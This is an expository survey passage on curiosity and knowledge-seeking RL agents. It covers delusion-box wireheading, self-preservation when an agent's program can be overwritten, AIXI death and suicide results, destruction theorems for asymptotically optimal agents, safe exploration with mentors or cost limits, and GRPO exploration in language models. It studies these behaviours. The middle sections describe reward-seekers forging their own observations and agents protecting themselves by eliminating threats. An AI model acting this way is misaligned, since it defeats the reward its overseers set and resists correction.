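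Orseau and colleagues also report that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The value function can explain this, because at the bottom of a featureless pit every environment predicts the same observations, so the agent has no more information to gain. If it could have collected another 100 bits elsewhere, it loses them by falling in. But the agent needs some evidence that the pit is a trap, because otherwise an unexplored pit looks as promising as an unexplored corridor.

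### Runs in small mazes

Leike and Hutter show that a program can come arbitrarily close to an optimal knowledge-seeking policy if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough. Experiments use much smaller sets of possible worlds. Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in various toy problems.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built versions of these agents that run in a web browser. In a maze with a source of noise, the entropy-seeker and the "square" agent, which follows Orseau's original idea, stayed with the noise instead of exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally.

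Another maze had 10 by 10 cells, one of which gave a reward 75% of the time. When the agents modelled each cell separately, KL-KSA explored far more than the other two. By step 200 it had long since visited every cell it could reach, but it was still exploring because it could learn a little more about how likely each cell was to give a reward.

These runs support the claim about noise. They measure how much of the maze each agent covered, so they do not test self-protection. They also use approximate planning, which can produce odd results. In one comparison, a reward-seeking Bayesian agent earned significantly less reward than the square and entropy-seeking agents, and Aslanides had no good hypothesis about the cause.

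### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything soon learns to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau use this example to introduce a more general shortcut, the *delusion box*, which lets an agent write its own observations. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors:

o = d(o_world)

The agent writes the program d as part of each action. At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask what four ideal agents would do once they had explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists.

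The *reward-seeker* reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is its probability that the box exists and r̄ is the reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box no later than when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

It needs to be two-thirds sure if its expected reward is 0.5, and about 91% sure if its expected reward is 0.9. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still sees the world.

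The *goal-seeker* earns one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point's value halves with each step of delay. Unlike the reward-seeker, it has to replace its observations to benefit from the box. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display the required observations in three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128.

The *prediction-seeker* earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce something simple, such as a blank screen, and then predicts that every time.

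The *knowledge-seeker* does not keep using the box. It already knows what its own program will display, so the display can't help it distinguish between the worlds that contain a box. It has to look at real observations to rule out more of those worlds. It may still try the box a few times to find out how it works.

The first three agents score points for what an observation shows, and they can forge one that shows anything. Only the knowledge-seeker behaved as intended, because it scores points for how much an observation differs from what it could already predict, and it can always predict its own forgery.

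Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these results rather than formally prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker assumes an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also analyse the early type of knowledge-seeker, which is attracted to noise. In a world with a real source of randomness, it could neglect exploration even without using the box. KL-KSA should resist both the box and the noise, because a forgery and a coin flip each have an information gain of zero.

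Aslanides put a reward-seeking agent in a maze where one cell let it modify itself so that every observation gave the maximum reward. The agent searched for the ordinary reward until that cell came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight there and did nothing useful afterwards.

### An agent that the world can rewrite

The box alone can't kill an agent, so Ring and Orseau next place the agent's own program inside the world, where both the agent and the environment can overwrite it. An agent dies, in this sense, when its program is replaced by one that no longer pursues the original goal. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which earns a point at every step where its original program is intact.

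They show that the ideal reward-seeker becomes identical to the survival agent in a simple case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing and sets the box to show zero reward. The original program can award itself 1 point per step for as long as it stays intact, so survival is all it needs. It may then stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent presses a certain button. The agent learns not to press the button, so it will never find out if the button later becomes harmless.

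Depending on its goal, the goal-seeker may first make itself safe and then use the box, or it may pursue the goal in the real world if that is not too dangerous. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice. It needs information about the world to stay safe, but each look may bring a wrong prediction, and if it avoids this by having the box show it a blank screen, it can't see danger coming.

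The knowledge-seeker also has to stop the environment from rewriting it, because a replacement program would not choose informative actions. But it gets no reward just for staying intact, so it doesn't become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau expect it to be somewhat more timid than an immortal knowledge-seeker but otherwise to behave as designed. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

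However, "as designed" is a narrow standard. A knowledge-seeker could also protect itself by eliminating threats, and its score would include no penalty for doing so.

### The dark room

The prediction-seeker staring at its blank screen is a version of the *dark-room problem*, an objection to theories, most famously the free energy principle, in which living things act to minimise surprise. The objection is that if animals only minimised surprise, they would find a dark, silent room and stay there.

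The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to eating on any given day. A day with food then carries about 0.01 bits of surprise and a day without food about 6.6 bits, so the animal minimises surprise by leaving the room to find a meal. This works only if the expectation of food stays fixed and so functions as a preference. If the animal revised the expectation after a week in the dark, hunger would become unsurprising.

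A second reply changes what the agent minimises. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that minimising a certain class of objectives based on *divergence*, the distance between two probability distributions, produces a mixture of seeking reward and seeking information. For example, if the target is half light and half dark, permanent darkness has a divergence of 1 bit from it, although darkness is not surprising at any single moment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes KL-KSA's information gain in the same notation as active inference (the account of action that goes with the free energy principle), so a modeller can give an agent either motivation.

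The first reply doesn't help Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, because it has no fixed expectations and its predictions adapt to whatever it sees. Giving it fixed expectations would get it out of the dark room but not away from the delusion box, since an agent that expects food can program the box to show it food. A reward for information gain deals with both problems, because a dark room and fake food are equally uninformative.

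### When survival is no longer worth much

The knowledge-seeker protects itself only because it expects to learn more later. Suppose an action would teach it b bits and then destroy it with probability p, and that it could otherwise learn R more bits in its lifetime. If the opportunity won't come again, the agent compares b + (1 − p)R with R, and goes ahead when

b > pR

With a 10% risk of destruction and 1,000 bits left to learn, the agent takes the risk only to gain more than 100 bits. That threshold falls to 1 bit when 10 bits are left, and to 0.01 bits when 0.1 bits are left. Where the entropy bound limits how much the agent can learn, the amount left, R, shrinks as it learns, so it becomes willing to take the same risk for less information.

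If the opportunity remains open, the agent can save it until last. For example, an archive might hold 3 bits and destroy the agent as soon as it has read them, while 10 other bits are available elsewhere at one per step. Without discounting, the best plan is to collect the 10 bits and then enter the archive, for a total of 13. With a discount factor γ, waiting one step gains 1 bit but reduces the archive's value by 3(1 − γ) bits, so the agent enters immediately if γ is below two-thirds. An agent that looks only one step ahead also enters immediately, because 3 bits are more than 1. An agent that would otherwise wait enters at its last step if its lifetime is fixed, even if it has collected few of the other 10 bits.

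KL-KSA's two reported virtues therefore limit each other. If the agent can't work out from outside what is at the bottom of a pit, then once it has learned everything else, jumping in is the only plan that offers any information, and a perfect maximiser jumps. It can keep out of a trap for good only if it can learn enough about the trap without entering it, or never runs out of better things to learn. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a related result for reward-seekers in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Under an assumption about the true environment, any agent certain to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

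When a knowledge-seeker has nothing left to learn, every action scores zero, including the fatal ones. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, so whether a fully informed knowledge-seeker survived would depend on that order.

### What death scores

Suppose a lever is equally likely to be harmless or fatal. Pulling it provides information, and the amount depends on how the theory represents death.

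Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the absence of any further observation. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can weed them all out. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

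L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action)

They prove that, for a reward-maximiser, this is equivalent to a world with an extra "death" observation that repeats forever and gives a reward of 0.

The equivalence doesn't extend to a knowledge-seeker. If death produces an observation, the agent gains 1 bit by pulling the lever, whether it lives or dies. If death produces no observation, the agent gains 1 bit only when it survives, an average of half a bit. The agent therefore values pulling the lever twice as highly when death produces an observation, although the danger is the same.

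The zero point of the score matters even more. Martin and colleagues prove that an ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, provided it has some action with a value other than zero. The same agent seeks certain death if all its rewards are negative. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to switch the agent from avoiding death to seeking it. Adding a constant to every reward ordinarily doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but here the reward for death stays at 0 while the others move.

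If death ends the history and scores 0, then for KL-KSA it can at best tie with living, because information gain is never negative. But the early score, −ρ(h), is always negative, so an agent with this score would do better by dying than by learning anything. Ring and Orseau's setting avoids the problem because observations continue after something has rewritten the agent. Elsewhere, a designer could avoid it by using 1 − ρ(h). The same fault can enter an ordinary curiosity reward. If a designer subtracts 0.1 bits per step to encourage speed, an ideal agent that expects to learn less than that from each future step has a reason to end its own history.

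Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a "tripwire", so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

An ideal agent can also misjudge the danger it is in. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one with a 10% chance of death at every step, and the two otherwise look the same. If it survives 50 steps, its probability for the dangerous world falls to about 0.5%, even if it is in that world and its next step still carries a 10% risk. Only its own death could count as evidence for the dangerous world, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero. A knowledge-seeker with the same prior would update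 in the same way, since its goal doesn't affect how it learns from an observation. For either agent, though, survival is not evidence about a danger it has always avoided, such as stepping off a cliff.

Correcting an agent's probabilities can make it ignore the risk of death completely. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action has a 90% chance of ending the world and otherwise reveals which of two worlds is real. Another has a 50% chance of ending the world and otherwise reveals nothing. An entropy-seeker whose probabilities leave out the chance of the world ending scores the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it picks the useless one. Leike and Hutter's remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The scores then become 1 bit and 0, so the agent picks the informative action. But it now plans as if the world could never end, even though the action it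 picks has a 90% chance of ending it.

### Ignorance instead of death

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of goals, including those of Orseau's agents. They question whether the missing probability has much to do with death, and say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. A program that stops may just have failed to predict what comes next.

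They propose treating the shortfall as ignorance. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent then has a set of them, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible futures. To value an action, they use a *Choquet integral*, which here amounts to assuming the worst of those futures.

For a reward-seeker, this makes no difference. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives 1 point, while action 2 gives 2 points but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth two-thirds. They prove that, for discounted rewards of this kind, the Choquet integral gives the same value as the standard calculation. If the agent rescaled its probabilities instead, action 2 would seem to be worth 2.

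The choice of reading could make a large difference for the early knowledge-seeker. Under the death reading, a missing future scores 0, which is better than any score −ρ(h) can give. Under the ignorance reading, it scores as badly as the least instructive future the agent might have, so the agent no longer has that reason to prefer dying. For an agent that maximises information gain, the least instructive future adds 0 bits, the same as death, and the agent avoids the shortfall under either reading.

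Avoiding the shortfall may still not protect a robot's body. If a machine crushes the robot and its camera then returns only black frames, simple programs can predict those frames forever, so there is no shortfall in probability. The robot avoids the machine only because it expects to learn nothing from black frames, and it would have no reason to stay away if it expected the wreckage to keep sending back new, learnable observations.

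## Preventing exploration from destroying the agent

Video games restart after a death, but they still show how a curiosity reward affects an agent's response to danger. Two reports from 2018 seem to conflict. One describes curious agents that avoid death, and the other describes a curious agent that keeps returning to things that could kill it.

### Staying alive and jumping over skulls

The purely curious agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* avoided dying although they were not explicitly rewarded for surviving. The researchers had withheld the end-of-game signal because it alone can teach an agent to play well. For example, an agent that earns 1 point for every step it is alive, and nothing after death, can get a high score in Breakout just by trying to stay alive. If its rewards are negative instead, it tries to end the game as quickly as possible, as Martin and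 colleagues' ideal agents would. Without the signal, death is like any other change in the game, and a curious agent has a reason to avoid it only if what follows is boring. In these games, death returns the agent to an opening that it can already predict.

The agents were therefore cautious because dying restarted the game. By the same reasoning, an agent would have a reason to die if each death started a new level.

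Burda and colleagues noticed the opposite tendency in their random network distillation (RND) agent, which also received the game's score as a reward. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get reliably, it often spent its time interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges, and its behaviour in Pitfall! was similar. They tentatively suggest that it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so it had seen them less often than safe ones. Their plot of the bonus over one game fits this explanation. Eight of the spikes they label came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four came when it lost a life.

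In both papers, the reward is an error that shrinks as things become familiar. Every game passes through the opening, so the agent gets little reward there. A skull rarely slides under the agent's feet, so the reward is high when one does, even though the agent might die. Dying sends the agent back to the familiar opening, so an agent that maximises this reward should often take risks but rarely die.

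How much risk it takes depends on the cost of a restart. Suppose a safe step earns 0.1, a jump over the skull earns 0.5, and each death costs the agent 20 steps on familiar ground that earn nothing. If it dies on a fraction p of its jumps, repeated jumping earns

0.5/(1 + 20p)

per step on average. That is better than staying safe as long as p is below 20%. If the bonus for a jump falls to 0.2 as jumping becomes familiar, the limit drops to 5%.

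Permanent death makes the agent more careful, but it may still take risks that eventually kill it. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying safe forever at 0.1 points per step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. If the bonus stays at 0.5 per jump and each jump has a probability p of killing the agent, jumping until death is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which is more than 10 when p is below about 4%. An agent that faces a 3% risk would therefore keep jumping, and would last about 33 jumps on average.

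A designer who wants an agent to explore a simulator well has a reason to keep the penalty for dying small. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on the RND bonus alone discovered more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when their curiosity return continued into the next game, and one run reached 21 rooms. But an agent trained that way has learned that dying only loses it the time it takes to get back. If the designer then puts the same policy in a robot, it will underestimate the harm a fall can do.

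### What asymptotic optimality demands

A robot that can't restart might try to explore just enough to learn its task. Theorists have asked how much exploration that requires and whether an agent can survive it. Their usual standard is asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter defined strong and weak forms of it in 2011.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The *value* V of a policy after a history h is its expected discounted future reward, divided by the total weight of the discount factors, so it also lies between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could still achieve after h. The agent's shortfall is then

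V*(h) − V(h)

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, this shortfall approaches zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average shortfall over all its steps so far approaches zero.

For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines that pay 1 point with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The strong form requires the agent's probability of choosing the worse machine to approach zero. The weak form requires only that the share of its plays on that machine approach zero. Under the weak form, the agent may therefore deliberately return to the worse machine at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, since these steps make up an ever smaller share of the total.

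Both forms compare the agent's performance with the best still possible after h. At the bottom of a pit, the best policy does as badly as any other, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as optimal. A stricter standard, sublinear regret, requires the agent to do as well on average as the best policy could have done from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed to meet the stricter standard in environments without traps would fall into traps in environments that had them. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that even the more lenient standard is dangerous.

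### Trying everything

The proof uses the *No Heaven* assumption that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent may get the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but no course of action gives it nearly the maximum forever. The assumption is there because an agent that knew it had found such a course of action could safely stop exploring.

The central step is the "try everything" lemma. Take any plan of finite length that a program could specify, and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The lemma says that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often. The argument is easiest to follow with a plan of one step, pulling a lever:

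1. Suppose the agent passes the lever again and again, but pulls it only five times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine another world that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth pull, and then gives the maximum reward forever. A program for this world needs only a small addition to the program for the real one, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never makes the sixth pull, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
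4. In the imagined world, pulling the lever has a value of 1 every time the agent passes it. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption, so its shortfall doesn't approach zero.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined world, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument rules out any other final number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this to longer plans by induction on plan length.

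If a jump from a roof replaces the lever, and each jump has at least a 2% chance of destroying the agent, then the agent's chance of surviving n jumps is at most 0.98ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. By the lemma, the agent keeps jumping as long as it can, so its chance of surviving forever is zero.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions eventually.

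### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent, so the agent's destruction is not guaranteed. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation from which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, such as 2%. Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitation" for the case where the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. Either the event happens, or the opportunities to cause it stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time.

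Nothing in the proof is specific to harm. An asymptotically optimal agent that could keep entering a lottery would also eventually win it.

"Incapacitation" is an interpretation of the mathematics, and it fits some agents better than others. Cohen and colleagues point out that a chess program can't destroy itself, but no one would call it incapacitated. They compare the human case to mental hospitals, where even a pen can give a patient the means of self-harm. Some capable agents may also be exceptions. For example, an agent that kept making backup copies of itself might lose the practical ability to destroy them all while keeping its other powers.

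The theorem also includes no timescale. "Infinitely often" could mean once every million years, and an agent that explored so rarely might outlast any practical use for it. The result is therefore a poor guide to how soon a particular robot will break. It does show that a designer can't have both lasting safety and asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, unless the agent ends up somewhere it can no longer be destroyed.

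The theorem covers the main agents that have this guarantee, including BayesExp, Inq and an agent based on Thompson sampling. According to Cohen and colleagues, these three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. The theorem excludes an ε-greedy agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t at step t only because that agent isn't asymptotically optimal in general. It could miss something that is visible only at increasingly rare moments, and its random actions can still make it fall off a roof.

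### A Bayesian agent that gives up on a lever

An agent that simply maximises its expected reward may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives ½ point. The lever gives nothing before some unknown step i, and 1 point per pull from then on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that the lever never pays, and a probability of

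1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2))

that it starts paying at step i. For i = 0, this is ¼.

If the agent never touches the lever, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it pulls the lever once at step 0, keeps pulling if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe action for good. With probability ¼ it gets 1 point per step forever, a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step, which leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Together these give

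0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so the best policy must explore at some point.

Now suppose the agent pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the lever had started paying by then, and the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if a working lever paid out from the very next pull, trying again would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

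which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never pulls it again. By the same arithmetic, another pull can be worthwhile only if the chance that the lever will ever pay is above 1 in 11.

If the lever starts giving reward at step 1,000, this agent will earn half the reward it could have earned for the rest of its existence, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI can stop exploring for a similar reason. Theorists have usually regarded this as a defect, but Cohen and colleagues say it seems reasonable given their theorem. Giving up on the lever would look even better if the lever could also kill the agent.

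### Why the theorem doesn't cover KL-KSA

KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent that maximises expected information gain, reportedly avoids inescapable traps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because KL-KSA doesn't seek reward and so isn't guaranteed to reach optimal reward in every computable environment. If it can already predict that the sixth pull of a lever would give the maximum reward forever and show it nothing new, its objective gives it no reason to pull.

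KL-KSA can also leave a lever alone once it would learn less from another pull than from its other options. The agent in the theorem has to pull the lever again however sure it is of the result, because the guarantee covers even the worlds it considers extremely unlikely. The title of Cohen and colleagues' paper therefore refers to the curiosity of reward-seeking agents, which explore everything in case it yields reward.

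BayesExp and Inq explore as KL-KSA would, but the theorem applies to them because they also guarantee optimal reward. Lacking that guarantee does not make KL-KSA safe, since it may still enter a trap when it has nothing better left to learn.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid testing dangerous actions itself by letting someone else choose what to do when it needs to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, described an agent that hands whole episodes to a human mentor. Its probability of doing so is

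p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the information it expects to gain from the episode, about both the world and the mentor's way of acting, and η is a constant. As long as p is below 1, each episode's expected gain is at least p × IG, or p²/η. The agent starts with only finite uncertainty, so the sum of p² over all episodes must also be finite, and p shrinks towards zero. The mentor may never be entirely free, though. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to only about 1.64, but the expected number of calls would grow without limit.

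Mentee, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper, decides at every step instead of once per episode. It hands over control with probability

β = Σ_m Σ_k [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (η/m) × IG(m, k))

Here m is the length of a possible period under the mentor, and k, which runs from 0 to m − 1, is how many steps ago that period could have started. For each m there are m values of k, so the weights add up to 1 and β is a proper probability. When Mentee keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

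Cohen and colleagues prove that β approaches zero and that Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof requires the real world and the mentor's policy to be among Mentee's hypotheses, a prior with finite entropy, and a discount that doesn't make the agent ever more far-sighted. The mentor must not lead the agent into disaster, but doesn't have to be an expert.

Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 mazes like those used for Inq, but with traps added. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps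 (±2.5 percentage points).

Mentee was the only learner with a mentor that knew where the traps were, so its win over the other learners mostly shows how valuable that knowledge is. Its win over the mentor is more informative, because Mentee learned from the mentor's random wandering and then made better use of the rewards it found.

The guarantee doesn't cover all of the agent's safety. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what the mentor has shown it. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current position, so if Mentee falls into a pit, it meets the standard by doing as well as the mentor would from the bottom.

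### Comparing the agent with a mentor who never fell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to any standard of this kind. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee success here. But if the standard only compares what the agent does with what is still possible, an agent that goes to Hell counts as successful from the next step on.

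Plaut and colleagues imagine running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor ends up in Heaven and the agent in Hell, the agent's loss keeps growing. Their algorithm makes the average loss per step approach zero while the agent asks for help less and less often. They believe it is the first algorithm with such a guarantee for an environment that has infinitely many states, allows irreversible mistakes and never resets the agent.

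The algorithm takes an action without help only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within a distance ε of the present one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. This relies on the assumption, called *local generalisation*, that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. If a distance of 1 can change the chance of disaster by at most L, then acting without help adds a risk of at most Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, each unsupervised mistake adds at most 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster.

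Such risks still add up. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper on the same problem, scores an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The total risk therefore has to shrink, not just the average risk per step, so the algorithm uses a smaller ε the longer the agent has to run.

The price is a large number of questions. Over T steps, in a state space with n dimensions, both the total loss and the number of questions grow roughly as

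T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Leaving out constant factors, in a million steps the agent asks on about 3% of them if n is 1, 10% if n is 2, and 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, halving that share would take a run about 4 million times as long. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the algorithm would help only if something reduced them to a few that matter.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

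### Caution without a mentor

Cohen and colleagues list several older remedies that don't require a mentor to be available. Each relies instead on an assumption about what the agent already knows.

An agent can restrict itself to actions that probably allow it to return to its current state. This would stop it from jumping into a pit if it can predict that it won't be able to climb out. The rule also forbids harmless irreversible actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, using a key consumes it, so an agent that strictly followed this rule would never unlock a door.

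A pessimistic agent considers every world that fits its data and maximises its expected reward in the worst of them. This approach assumes the real world is among those it considers. If the agent is very uncertain, nearly every new action has a terrible worst case, so the agent avoids them. Pessimism doesn't help in the Heaven or Hell problem, because both actions have the same worst case.

An agent can also practise in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage, but the simulator has to contain the dangers the agent will meet outside. Cohen and colleagues compare this stage of learning to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, and hope the child grows up with a good enough sense of which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

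The simplest arrangement is a fixed list of permitted actions. In *Guardian* (2025), an external rule marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden, and the agent explores only the allowed ones, with a bonus for varied behaviour included in its reward. The agent can then explore freely, as long as somebody has already written a correct rule. The rule must also account for delayed harm, because an agent accelerating towards a wall comes to no harm until after it is too late to brake.

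### Seeking information within a cost limit

Two recent methods combine a curiosity reward with a learned estimate of danger. In both, the agent tracks a *cost* alongside the reward, such as 1 for each collision. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost per episode, and the agent must stay within it both during and after training.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from at least one policy that the designer knows to be safe. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and estimates σ, the model's uncertainty about the result of each action. Among the policies it considers safe, it chooses the one it expects to encounter the most uncertainty, using σ as the curiosity reward. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward.

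The set of safe policies grows as the agent learns, so curiosity gives it more policies to choose from. Suppose the limit on harm is 10 and a known safe policy could cause at most 6. The agent may then try a slightly different policy that could add at most 3, because the total would be at most 9. If the data it collects lower the first policy's worst case to 4, the agent may also try policies that could add as much as 6. An agent that pursued only the task reward within its original safe set might never find the best policy, because that policy may lie outside the set.

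The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise, and the version that works from camera images only approximates the method. According to As and colleagues, this version violated the safety constraints significantly less often than other methods, a weaker result than zero violations.

SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, doesn't need a separate period of pure exploration. It plans with the task reward and the curiosity reward together:

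r + (λ₁ + λ₂) × σ

where λ₁ rewards exploring and λ₂ rewards enlarging the set of safe policies. When it estimates danger, it also adds uncertainty to the cost:

c + λ₃ × σ

The planner therefore scores an unfamiliar place highly, but the safety check also assigns it a high potential cost. The agent goes there only if the worst that might happen would stay within its remaining cost limit.

At every step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the planned action and then follows a cautious *prior policy* supplied by the designer. If the total exceeds a set limit, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 brings the total to 9, so the agent takes it. A riskier action with an estimate of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the agent would follow the prior policy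 instead.

The agent trains its policy in its learned model of the world, where it can crash without harm. Whenever the real agent would have to hand over control, the simulated run ends, and the agent receives as reward a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger a handover, unless the prior policy would do better than anything it could safely do itself.

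Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode and its average loss relative to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the destruction theorem because SOOPER's guarantee covers far fewer environments. It assumes that the result of an action depends smoothly on the current state and the action, apart from noise. A lever that has done nothing five times in the same state then can't lead to heaven on the sixth pull, so the agent has no reason to keep trying it.

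In simulation, the prior policies learned with altered physics, and the agents then continued learning with the true physics. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on all five tasks and did at least as well as any rival method that also stayed within it. SOOPER then learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car past three tyres to a goal, choosing an action 60 times a second. Over five runs, it ended up earning about twice the reward of its prior policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

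That is good evidence that a robot can keep a curiosity reward while learning outside a simulator. But the limit applies to an average cost, so it suits minor collisions better than ones that destroy the robot. If a single collision would destroy it, a limit of 0.01 still permits a risk of about 1% in every episode. The method also needs someone to return the car to the start after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues say they have yet to solve how to limit risk in particular states and how to learn from a single run without resets.

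## Curiosity rewards in language models

A language model that gets a maths problem wrong comes to no harm and can try again at once, so its trainers can let it explore freely. Their usual problem is that it explores too little.

### How training narrows a model

Developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to teach models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each final result, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The model's actions are *tokens*, the words or pieces of words it writes one after another. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration is hard here because only the final result earns a reward and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

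In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, the adjustment for answer i depends on its *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean)/std

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

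The advantage doesn't depend on how the model reached its result. If nine out of ten correct answers use algebra and the tenth uses a diagram, training reinforces algebra nine times as often, and the model gradually stops using diagrams.

The drawback appears in *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model solves one question half the time and another 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@100 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve the first question and never the second, pass@1 rises and pass@100 falls, both to 50%. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder form of this. GRPO improved pass@k for small k, but for large k the model did worse than before training.

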